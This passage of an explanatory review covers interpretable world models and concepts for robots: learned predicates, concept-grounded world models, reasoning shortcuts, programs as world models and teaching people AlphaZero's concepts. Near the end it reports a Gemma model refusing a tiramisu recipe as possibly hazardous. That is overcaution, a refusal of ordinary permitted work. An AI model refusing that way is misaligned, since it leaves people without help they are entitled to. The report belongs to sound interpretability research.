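1. GPT-4 reads the remark and decides whether it needs a new predicate, here whether an object is graspable. It also notes that the answer for the plate is no.
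2. GPT-4 writes a program that answers the question from the sizes and positions of detected objects.
3. If the program's answer contradicts something the person has said, GPT-4 rewrites it. In one example, the first program for "on" required the upper block to lie entirely within the edges of the lower one. After a correction, it only required the two to overlap.
4. A separate algorithm compares the predicates before and after each action and learns when the action is possible and what it changes.

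The last step produces a world model whose states are lists of facts such as "the cup is on the plate". A standard planner can use this model to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

The researchers tested the robot in three simulated kitchen settings, where it had to put away objects, set a table or cook. It practised on ten simple tasks in each and then faced harder ones with new objects and new combinations of goals. The table gives the average success on the hardest tasks.

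| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Language model plans from object positions | 0% |
| The same, with the learned predicates describing the scene | 34% |
| The same, also checking whether each action is possible | 68% |
| Language model writes its own program, without human feedback | 38% |
| InterPreT | 73% |

The first three rows all use a language model as the planner, so comparing them shows how much the learned concepts contribute. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4 and might need fewer corrections. On a real robot arm, InterPreT succeeded in 40% of the hardest tasks. The rate was this low partly because longer plans gave the arm more chances to fail at a grasp or a placement.

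Training took 17 to 55 remarks per setting, while Han and colleagues report that earlier methods needed at least 500 labels for a single predicate. Learned concepts can also make later ones easier to teach. In the table-setting tasks, success on the hardest tests rose from 37% to 100% when the robot started with predicates from the simpler task of putting objects away.

The robot's designers supplied its basic actions and the software that detects objects. A person could therefore teach it "graspable" in terms of size, but not a concept that depends on something the software doesn't measure. The predicates can also only be true or false, even when they describe quantities that vary continuously. The robot treats the learned effects of its actions as certain, so it can't represent the chance that a cup will slip.

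### Asking for the most useful labels

If people have to label examples, a system can reduce their work by requesting only the labels it would learn most from. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, tried this with a model that judges the answers of chatbots. The model is a concept bottleneck, which means that it has to score each answer on named concepts before it can compute a reward. There are ten of them, including helpfulness, honesty and readability. The reward is

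r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀,

where c₁ to c₁₀ are the scores and the weights depend on the user's question. A label states which of two answers is better on one concept, for example which is more honest.

The system picks the labels with the highest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose two equally plausible versions of the model estimate the chance that the first answer is more honest. If both estimates are 50%, a label would not help decide between the versions, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one estimate is 90% and the other is 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would favour one version over the other, and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

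Choosing labels this way produced accurate concept scores with fewer labels than choosing them at random. It made no clear difference to how well the model predicted which answer people would prefer, so the benefit was a more readable model. GPT-4o supplied all the labels, so the experiment does not show how long people would take to provide them or how consistent they would be.

### Disagreement and inconsistent answers

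People in the same household may want different things from a robot. Bobu and colleagues handle this by sharing the features and learning a separate reward for each person. If one person wants the cup high and another wants it low, the robot needs to represent its height for both of them. This approach is convincing for heights and distances, but it works less well for "tidy", which may mean a clear floor to one person and alphabetical bookshelves to another. The robot would then need two features.

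Pooling similarity answers can hide such a disagreement. If half of the people say that A is most like B and the other half say C, the learned space puts B and C at about the same distance from A, although nobody sees it that way. The studies provide little evidence on how often this would happen, because the researchers recruited small groups from universities and, in *SIRL*, told everyone which two features mattered.

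Even one person's answers can be inconsistent. Some participants in the *SIRL* study judged the same movements differently depending on the viewing angle, and some struggled to choose when both features had changed. Bobu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to answers that took a long time. Feature traces tolerate small mistakes better, because a brief wobble affects only a few of the hundreds of comparisons a trace provides.

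Noise is a more serious problem when the robot has to notice that a feature is missing. A clumsy push and a push about an unknown feature look much the same to the robot, since its existing features explain neither. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting more data would average out the noise but is too slow for a robot that has to react at once. If the robot sets a strict threshold for how well its features must explain a push, it will keep asking its owner to teach it features that don't exist, but a lenient threshold will make it misread real corrections.

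### Features nobody thought to teach

A robot can look for some missing features by itself. Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, have an agent search its records for situations that look identical but seem to call for different actions. Their example is tutoring software that gives the same exercise to every student who solved the last one, although some of those students are frustrated. The agent splits such a situation into two hypothetical cases, works out the best policy with and without the split, and calculates

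score = (difference between the two policies) × (improvement in expected reward).

If the score is high enough, the agent asks its designer for a feature that separates the cases, such as a camera that detects frustration. In a small maze where two places looked the same but required different moves, the agent found the right split. A program acted as the designer, so it is unclear whether a person could have guessed which feature the agent needed.

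This method would not detect that the vase matters, because separating "intact" from "broken" does not improve the robot's reward and so scores zero. Corrections can reveal it, but only if the owner sees the robot heading towards the vase in time to intervene. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses the related problem of how a robot can request explanations that repair a misaligned reward.

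Similarity queries have an advantage here because the owner does not have to think of the vase beforehand. The owner only has to notice that one of three recordings ends with shards on the floor. However, this works only if a query includes a recording of the vase breaking. If the vase breaks in 1% of the robot's runs and the system picks recordings at random, only about three queries in a hundred will include one.

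## The view that states should be built from named concepts or code

Designers can also fix the meanings before a robot starts to learn. They write a list of concepts, such as "the vase is broken", and the robot's state consists of one value for each. The robot only has to learn grounding, which means recognising each concept in its camera images. Its owner can read the state without a probe or a translator. Some researchers also write down how the concepts change, as logical rules, physical equations or program code.

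### Concept-grounded world models

Andreoni and colleagues built a system of this kind, the concept-grounded world model, and tested it on two grid games. In Two Rooms, an agent must step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the other room without stepping on lava. The game has a 9 × 15 grid and six concepts: agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door. In Ice Slider, the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge of the grid, and it must stop on the goal.

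The model has two parts:

1. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a truth value between 0 and 1 for every concept on every square. A state in Two Rooms therefore has 9 × 15 × 6 = 810 values, and each has a name, such as "lava on square (4, 7)".
2. The predictor has nothing to learn. It applies written rules, for instance that an agent on square (1, 2) that moves right will be on square (1, 3) unless there is a wall there.

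The researchers use a version of logic that allows values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If a and b are truth values, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. "Eventually a" joins the values of a at all time steps with "or", and "always a" joins them with "and". During training, the researchers can then calculate how a small change in the encoder would make a rule more or less true.

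The training labels describe only whole runs of the game. In Two Rooms, each run has three labels, which record whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. A run of 40 moves contains 41 images and more than 33,000 concept values, none of which has a label. The missing information comes from the rules. For example, lava ends the run, so if the label shows that the agent stepped on lava, it must have done so on the last move. The square it entered on that move must contain lava, and the squares it crossed earlier cannot contain any.

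The encoder learns by minimising

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λL_H.

- L_spec compares the truth value of a statement about the run, such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal", with the label.
- L_cons penalises violations of rules that hold in every run, such as "there is exactly one agent".
- L_pred compares the predicted next state with the state the encoder computes from the next image.
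- L_H discourages truth values from settling near 0 or 1 too early. Its weight λ falls to zero by the middle of training.

### A rule that training can satisfy in the wrong way

One of the rules is that if the agent moves right but stays where it is, and the door is not in the way, the square to its right is a wall. Let α be the truth value of the "if" part and β the truth value of "wall". The truth value of the whole rule is

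1 − α(1 − β).

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, this is 0.28. Training can increase it by raising β, so that the encoder recognises the wall, or by lowering α, so that the encoder no longer places the agent on that square. If the encoder outputs 0 for "agent" on every square, α is always 0 and the rule is perfectly true, even though the encoder has learned nothing about walls.

Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient into the "if" part. Training then treats α as a fixed number, so it can improve the rule only by changing β. They measured recognition with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed concepts and false alarms. In Two Rooms the full method scored 1.00, compared with 0.25 without the block and 0.63 without L_H.

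### The comparison with LeWorldModel

The researchers compared their concept-grounded model with LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding model. They gave LeWorldModel several advantages, including a separate vector for each square, a reward at every time step and about four times as many training steps. But they gave their own model the complete and correct rules of the game, which LeWorldModel had to learn.

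LeWorldModel's states were read with a linear probe trained to predict the true concepts from them. The table shows how well each model tracked the agent and the door, the two things that change in Two Rooms. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

| Model | Training runs | Current image | 10 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-grounded | 3,200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
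| Concept-grounded | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LeWorldModel with probe | 3,200 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| LeWorldModel with probe | 50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On a single image, the probe read LeWorldModel's states as accurately as the concept-grounded model recognised its own concepts, though the probe needed far more labels. The concept-grounded model was more accurate only along rollouts, where it applied exact rules and LeWorldModel applied rules it had learned. The written predictor therefore seems to have mattered more for accuracy than the named state did.

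The probe did so well partly because LeWorldModel kept one vector per square. The original version has a single vector of 192 numbers for the whole image. After 3,200 training runs, the score for the agent and the door was 0.90 on current images and about 0 on states imagined ten steps ahead. Reading the imagined states required an extra decoder, which may have caused some of the errors.

Written rules are not enough by themselves. NeSy-MM, an earlier model that combines rules with a neural network, received the same rules and labels but averaged a score of only 0.78 across all concepts in Two Rooms, even with 3,200 runs.

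### Planning with written rules

Andreoni and colleagues plan by writing the goal as a formula, such as "eventually, the agent is at the goal", and adjusting 128 candidate plans in parallel to make the formula as true as possible. For this step, they replace the products in the logic with minimums and maximums and add random noise. This combination worked best for planning, although minimums and maximums failed when used to train the encoder, probably because they pass a correction to only one value at a time.

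The concept-grounded model planned its whole route from the first image, while LeWorldModel could observe the game again every five moves. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved.

| Task | Concept-grounded | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and a door | 100% | 38% |
| Two Rooms with a changed door | 95% | 7% |
| Ice Slider, at most 20 moves | 100% | 69% |
| Ice Slider, fewest possible moves | 100% | 4% |

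Both models solved nearly every task in a version of Two Rooms with an open passage instead of a door. When the researchers added lava and changed the layout in every game, the concept-grounded model still solved 96%. With three times as much lava, it solved 88%, while LeWorldModel rarely reached the goal. LeWorldModel almost never succeeded when the shortest solution took more than 15 moves.

In the changed-door test, pressing the button makes the door open and close on alternate time steps, and the door crushes any agent in the doorway when it closes. The researchers rewrote the rules for movement and the door but did not retrain the encoder. LeWorldModel got no information about the new door, so its 7% result does not rule out that a learned model could adapt. But the test does show how precisely people can change a model by rewriting its rules. Text manuals also changed the predictions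 of a language-guided world model, but that model first had to learn how to use them.

A robot's owner could use the same method to write a goal such as "eventually the room is clean, and always the vase is intact". This requires no new training, as long as "vase intact" is on the list of concepts and the rules cover everything that can break a vase.

### What the method assumes

The model needs complete rules, concepts that are fully visible in the current image, and a world without randomness. A house meets none of these conditions. The rules would be incomplete, for example, because nobody can write down everything that might make a glass fall.

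The games also make recognition unusually easy. The encoder computes each square's values from only that square's 8 × 8 pixels, so it mostly has to learn the names of a few small pictures. Recognition would be harder in a photograph of a kitchen, which is not divided into squares that each contain one object.

Andreoni and colleagues propose two ways to relax the assumptions. One is to add learned continuous numbers to the named concepts, but the state would then again include numbers without names. The other is to learn missing rules from data. They warn that with weaker knowledge, a model may match its training labels while giving the concepts the wrong meanings.

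### Reasoning shortcuts

Suppose a cleaning robot has two concepts, "person ahead" and "wet floor", and has to stop if either is true. The only training labels are whether it should have stopped. An encoder that swaps the two concepts, so that it detects a person whenever there is a puddle and vice versa, still gets all the labels right. Marconato and colleagues have studied this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in systems that combine rules with neural networks. The mistake may go unnoticed until somebody uses the concepts for something else, such as a rule that the robot should greet people, which would make it greet puddles instead.

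The four possible situations are only a person, only a wet floor, both, or neither. The labels force the encoder to identify "neither" correctly, but it can assign each of the other three situations any of those three meanings. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets of meanings that fit the labels, and only one is right.

Several remedies are known:

- *More tasks.* Suppose another set of labels records whether the robot should have mopped, which depends only on the wet floor. Only four of the 27 sets of meanings still fit. In all four, the robot recognises every wet floor, but in three of them it can be wrong about whether a person is there when the floor is wet.
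- *Labels for the concepts themselves.* A few images marked "person" or "no person" rule out the swap.
- *Reconstruction.* If the model has to rebuild each situation from its concepts, it can't use the same reading for two different situations. This leaves six sets of meanings, one of which is the swap.
- *A restricted encoder.* If the encoder has to judge each object separately, it has fewer ways to mix them up. The encoder that looks at one square at a time is an example.
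- *Several encoders.* Designers can train copies from different random starting points and compare them. If the copies disagree about "person", the labels have not settled what it means. This doesn't correct the concept, but it shows people what to label.

The complete rules of the grid games seem to have prevented models from satisfying them without learning the right concepts. Of ten models trained on Ice Slider without L_H, seven satisfied the rules, and all seven had learned the right concepts. The other three never satisfied the rules. A household robot would have looser rules, so its designers could not assume that an encoder that satisfies them has learned the right concepts.

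### Physically interpretable world models

Truth values are poorly suited to continuous quantities such as a cart's position or a glass's distance from the edge of a table. The main attempt to build readable states for such quantities is *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024). The model's state includes numbers that represent physical quantities such as position and angle. Two kinds of knowledge link these numbers to their meanings.

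The first is a set of rough labels. Each image comes with samples from an interval around the cart's position instead of the exact position. If ξ̄ is the average of the samples and z is the number the encoder outputs, training minimises (z − ξ̄)². The labels rule out a state that mixes position and velocity, even one that predicts just as well.

The second is a set of known equations. The designers supply their form, and the model learns only the unknown constants, of which there are between four and ten. A simple equation for the cart would be

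xₜ₊₂ = xₜ₊₁ + (xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + k·aₜ₊₁,

where x is the position, a is the push on the cart, and k depends on its mass. The difference between two successive positions gives the velocity, so a single image is not enough to start a prediction. The model only has to learn k.

Mao and colleagues tested this on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and steering a small race car (Donkey Car). Each task had 60,000 recorded runs. They generated the rough labels by randomly shifting the true value and drawing 50 samples from an interval around the result. On a five-metre track, their widest intervals would cover half a metre, and their centres could be off by up to 25 centimetres.

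These shifts are as likely to go left as right, so they largely cancel out over thousands of images. But a real sensor might always read 20 centimetres too far, and a model trained on its readings would learn the same error.

The researchers compared one-stage encoders, which learned the physical quantities directly from images, with two-stage encoders, in which an image autoencoder trained first without physical labels and a second network then extracted the quantities from its output. The two-stage version with discrete codes in the autoencoder was usually the most accurate. On Donkey Car, its mean squared error was 0.03 with exact labels and 0.06 with the widest intervals, compared with 0.13 to 0.22 for the one-stage versions. A one-stage version did better on Lunar Lander with medium intervals. All these errors are relative to the average of the rough labels, not to the true state.

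In 30-step predictions, the physical models were more accurate than sequence models that had no equations. The learned constants came close to the true ones in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The Donkey Car constants had no true values to compare with, because the equations approximate the car as a bicycle.

An owner can answer some questions well using a state in metres and degrees. For example, the owner can decide that "near the edge" means within five centimetres and check every predicted position against that limit. Mao and colleagues suggest that a safety monitor could also use such states to detect that a car is about to enter an occupied lane. But there are no equations for whether a room is tidy or whether its owner wants to keep an old newspaper.

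### Four principles for physical states

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, set out a more general design in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*. They tested each principle on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. For the first three, they measured how well a model predicted the physical state.

1. *Give each part of the state its own job.* A self-driving car might have one part for its own motion, one for other road users and one for the rest of the scene. In the tests, separating physical variables from visual features reduced errors mainly in long predictions.
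2. *Make the state change when its meaning changes, and only then.* If f is a change to the image and g is the matching change to the state, the encoder should satisfy enc(f(x)) = g(enc(x)). Moving the picture of a cart to the right should raise its position and leave the angle of the pole alone. Training for this lowered the error at every prediction distance.
3. *Use whatever labels are available.* When there were labels for position but not for velocity, the researchers estimated velocity from successive positions. This also lowered the error at every distance.
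4. *Generate the image in separate parts.* Each part gets its own small decoder, which should be easier to verify mathematically than one large decoder.

The evidence for the fourth principle is weak. On Lunar Lander, splitting the decoder into three cut its size from about 361,000 parameters to 78,000 but raised the reconstruction error from 0.19 to 0.31. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is hard to accept for this game. They did not verify any of the smaller decoders, so the expected benefit is untested.

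The baseline state had 64 numbers, and only the first few had physical meanings. The rest could hold anything that helped the model draw the image or predict the next one. Named numbers can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. A partly labelled state can therefore look more readable than it is.

### World models written as programs

Instead of writing the rules themselves, designers can let a language model write them as a program. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, does this from an agent's experience and then uses the program to plan. For a household robot, such a program might contain the line

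`if robot.square == vase.square: vase.broken = True`

The owner, or someone who can read code, could see at once that the robot predicts that driving over the vase will break it. They could also notice that no line of code covers knocking the vase off a table.

A program that fits the robot's experience can still be wrong. If every key the robot has picked up was red, then "the robot can pick up keys" and "the robot can pick up red things" both fit the data. If the program contains the wrong rule, someone can find that line and correct it, which would be harder in a network, where the mistake would be spread over thousands of weights.

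In 2025, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues combined concepts supplied by people with generated code. People provide the facts a planner can use and the high-level actions available to it. A language model then uses recorded steps of the game to write programs that describe the detailed effects of each move.

Both approaches start from symbols. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the programs in WorldCoder take and return symbolic states, and the 2025 system observes game states, not images. A robot would still need an encoder that reliably turns its camera images into values such as `vase.broken`. Its owner could read the program that makes the predictions but would also have to trust the encoder.

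### Policies written from source code

A complete, correct program of the world can be very useful to a reader who understands it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave an AI coding agent the source code of games and simulators. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, read the code and wrote a program to act in each environment, which it could then test and revise. While playing, the finished program received only the observations an ordinary learning agent would get.

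The programs beat standard reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of 16 tasks. They also needed much less practice. In a small grid world where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the coding agent reached an 80% success rate in 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for Dreamer. In BabyAI, the coding agent wrote programs that succeeded every time on six kinds of instruction, without seeing any examples of the tasks.

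Much of this success did not depend on reading the source code. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with a coding agent that had only a description of each task. Access to the code improved the result on eight tasks, made it slightly worse on three and made no difference on five.

| Task | Reinforcement learning without a world model | Coding agent without source code | Coding agent with source code |
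|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, success rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| StarCraft battle against a larger army, win rate | 6% | 93% | 100% |
| Lunar Lander, score | 228 | 291 | 290 |
| Two-legged walker, score | 209 | 236 | 296 |

The source code helped most in a simulated kitchen where the agent could not practise and had few recordings of complete successes. The agent's programs completed all four chores in 92% of attempts with the source code and 3% without it. The recordings showed when a chore had earned a reward but not which chore it was, and the source code provided that information.

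The written programs did worst at precise movement. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, they averaged 17 points, about half the score of a network that just imitated the recordings. A household robot would need to move precisely as well as know which object goes where.

The policies are partly readable. In one StarCraft program, a long-range unit retreats when a close-range enemy comes within a distance of 2.8. A person can follow this rule and predict what the unit will do, but can't tell from the rule why the distance is 2.8. For a simulated running robot, the agent instead fitted a statistical formula to 10,000 recorded moves. The result is also a program, but a person would learn little more from reading it than from reading the weights of a small network.

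For a robot's owner, the study leaves out the two hardest steps, which are getting a world model and understanding it. The people who programmed each environment supplied its world model, but a house has no source code. A machine, rather than a person, had to understand the model. The researchers explained some of the resulting programs themselves but did not test whether other people could understand them or use them to predict what an agent would do.

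## The view that people should learn the machine's concepts

A robot that plans with named concepts can only make distinctions its designers had names for. Suppose a different robot learns its own states while stacking thousands of plates, and one of them tracks a combination of tilt, wetness and weight that comes before a stack slides. A translator would probably call such a stack "unstable". But the robot's owner also uses that word for stacks that wobble and never fall, so the translation loses part of what the robot has learned. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues think people should learn such concepts from the machine, with new words where necessary.

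### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) distinguish concepts that people and machines share from those that only people or only machines have. They expect the number of machine-only concepts to grow as systems surpass people. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and people still do not know the general idea behind it.

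Old words can also make a concept look more familiar than it is. Researchers called the neuron in the Amazon review model a "sentiment neuron", but what it tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A new label would remind people to look for the differences. People could also combine new words with old ones, for instance to ask for an answer that is good by the machine's standard but short.

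Chess provides some evidence on how many concepts people and machines share. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program trained without any human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain concepts people lack, or they may hold the same human concepts in a form the researchers did not test for, as happened with the colours of Othello discs.

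### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The main attempt to teach people a machine's concepts is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). AlphaZero is given the rules of chess, so it doesn't have to learn a world model. It learns a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and the network's activations are unlabelled states like those of a robot.

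Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another.

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Ideas that separate them must have developed late in training.
2. AlphaZero searches many possible continuations before it moves. From each search, the researchers took the line it chose and several lines it rated as clearly worse.
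3. They looked for a vector v that scores the chosen line higher at every step:

   minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for all t.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations at step t of the chosen line and a worse one, respectively. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero.

If the activations were (2, 5, 1) in the good line and (2, 1, 3) in the bad one, v = (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1. In practice, the method needs a minimum gap between the scores, because a vector of zeros would otherwise meet the condition. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

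Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether each concept could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions where v also separated the good line from a bad one. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. To pass, training on the concept's positions had to help more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

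The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and, for each set, extracted the main directions in which the activations varied. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct v better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 out of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Passing this filter shows only that an idea is poorly represented in human games. Grandmasters might know the idea but avoid it because it looks too risky.

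### Teaching four grandmasters

Four current or former world champions took part. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts, and no hint of which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

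| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure may be a misprint for 7 of 16, which would fit both the published improvement of 6 percentage points and the figures of 38% and 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

Overall, the share of correct moves rose from a quarter to just under half. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with that mix of gains and losses the error must be at least about 0.3. Even then, a gain of this size would be unusual by chance.

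The cause of the gain is less clear. The student network's test included a comparison with random positions, but the paper describes no such control for the grandmasters. Some of them might have improved as much after studying any surprising AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, although they think this less likely for players who routinely do so. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, because the researchers divided the puzzles between rounds at random and used only four per concept in each. They call the study a proof of concept.

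In one example, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a black pawn could advance to attack it, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences. White can later sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead, which wouldn't work if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster's score on puzzles testing this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

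Neither the players nor the researchers found a name for the concept. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the concept's two published puzzles have in common. They could only show that the concept was statistically related to known ideas such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which is one of the four senses of understanding, but they could not say what its states represent.

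### Neologism learning

People could use a new word to talk about such a concept. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to add a new word to a language model and then ask the model what the word means.

1. The researchers choose a concept, such as "answers of a single sentence", and collect questions with answers that show it. They also keep the model's ordinary answers for comparison.
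2. They add a word to the model's vocabulary. Its vector, called an embedding, starts as a copy of the one for an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
3. They add a request for an answer of the new kind to every question. Training adjusts only the new embedding, so that the chosen answers become more likely than the ordinary ones. The rest of the model stays frozen and behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.
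4. They ask the model for synonyms of the word, or put twelve open questions to it about what the word means. A second model condenses the replies to the questions into a description.
5. They replace the new word in the request with the synonym or description and check whether the answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The table shows results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from usual, and 100% means they showed the concept as strongly as the training examples.

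| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the word itself, even though the model had never seen a description of the concept during training. But they were not always accurate. The one for wrong answers specified misspellings and random strings of characters, which would produce bad answers but are not what "wrong" means.

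Single-word synonyms were stranger. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which suggested that the synonym was not the mistake it had seemed. The word also shortened the answers of a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person told that the concept meant "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it was about length.

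Some synonyms seem to come from the starting word rather than the training. The words for flattery and for frequent use of "like" both started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "unique" and "solitary". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

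Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, so "lack" can pass even though it misleads people. The researchers did not test whether people could use the descriptions to predict the model's answers. They also chose most of the concepts in advance from ones humans already had, so those concepts test the method and are not discoveries about the model.

An experiment in the position paper came closer to a machine's own concept. Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, the model wrote an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused because the ingredients might be hazardous. The refusal revealed that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, which no one could have learned from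 the English word "good". The effect on the scores was small, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

The method needs a model that takes words as input. Dynalang does, unlike Dreamer, so researchers could try to teach Dynalang a word for a recurring pattern in its states.

### How experts learn to see

Experts already have many concepts that other people lack. A radiologist has learned from examples, corrections and a technical vocabulary to see a suspicious mass where a layperson sees a grey smudge. Examples and corrections can teach some of this skill without the vocabulary. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, showed mammograms to people without medical training and gave them feedback after each response. As they learned to detect certain patterns of cancer, their eye movements changed. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero in much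 the same way.

For other concepts, a definition helps more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people could not reliably work out a concept from examples but could apply a definition that a computer program had learned. But good explanations are hard to produce. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), participants learned a strategy for choosing informative examples in electrical circuits and then tried to use it in two related areas. Explanations written by language models got higher ratings than short ones written by experts, but only the experts' explanations helped, and they helped only learners who had done better at the start.

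Medicine also has distinctions that no expert can see. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, while ophthalmologists apparently do no better than chance. In other cases, experts can work out at least part of what a network detects. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* compared tissue from more than 4,000 patients whom networks had rated as high or low risk. High ratings were associated with several known warning signs and with tumours that touched fat cells. Pathologists can look for this contact with fat cells and describe it in existing words, but the networks may have relied on something else that tends to occur with it.

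Learning from a robot also differs from learning from a science because the robot's owner needs to learn its wrong concepts as well as its right ones. Scientists keep a concept if it proves right about the world, but a robot will act on its wrong concepts too.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people need no new words, because a long enough description in ordinary language can convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are impractical, and ask readers to imagine describing a house every time they mentioned one. This is a good argument for abbreviations, but people could still learn the concept in ordinary language first. The AlphaZero concepts are stronger evidence against the objection, because nobody has managed to write a description that conveys them.

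Teaching also takes a lot of experts' time. The AlphaZero study needed four of the best players in the world to test 13 concepts, because a learner has to be close to understanding a concept already, which rules out most people. But not everyone has to learn from the machine directly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research that found human Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking with traditional strategies.

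In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transmission with 1,155 people and a control group. Participants made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach the 400-point links. One of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered this strategy, while a learning program discovered it within five minutes.

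The researchers divided participants into groups, each with five "generations", and each generation watched players from the one before. In 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, and all later players were people. The second generation learned the machines' strategy in all 15 groups, and the strategy survived to the last generation in nine. About 30% to 50% of people in each generation described the strategy in their own words, so they were not just copying moves.

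But this strategy fits in one sentence. In pilot tests, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Some of what a robot represents may likewise be too much for people to remember, even if they have a name for it. Schut and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only concepts that a student network could learn from a few examples. This makes sense for improving at chess, but the robot's owner needs the concepts that matter for safety, which may be hard to teach.

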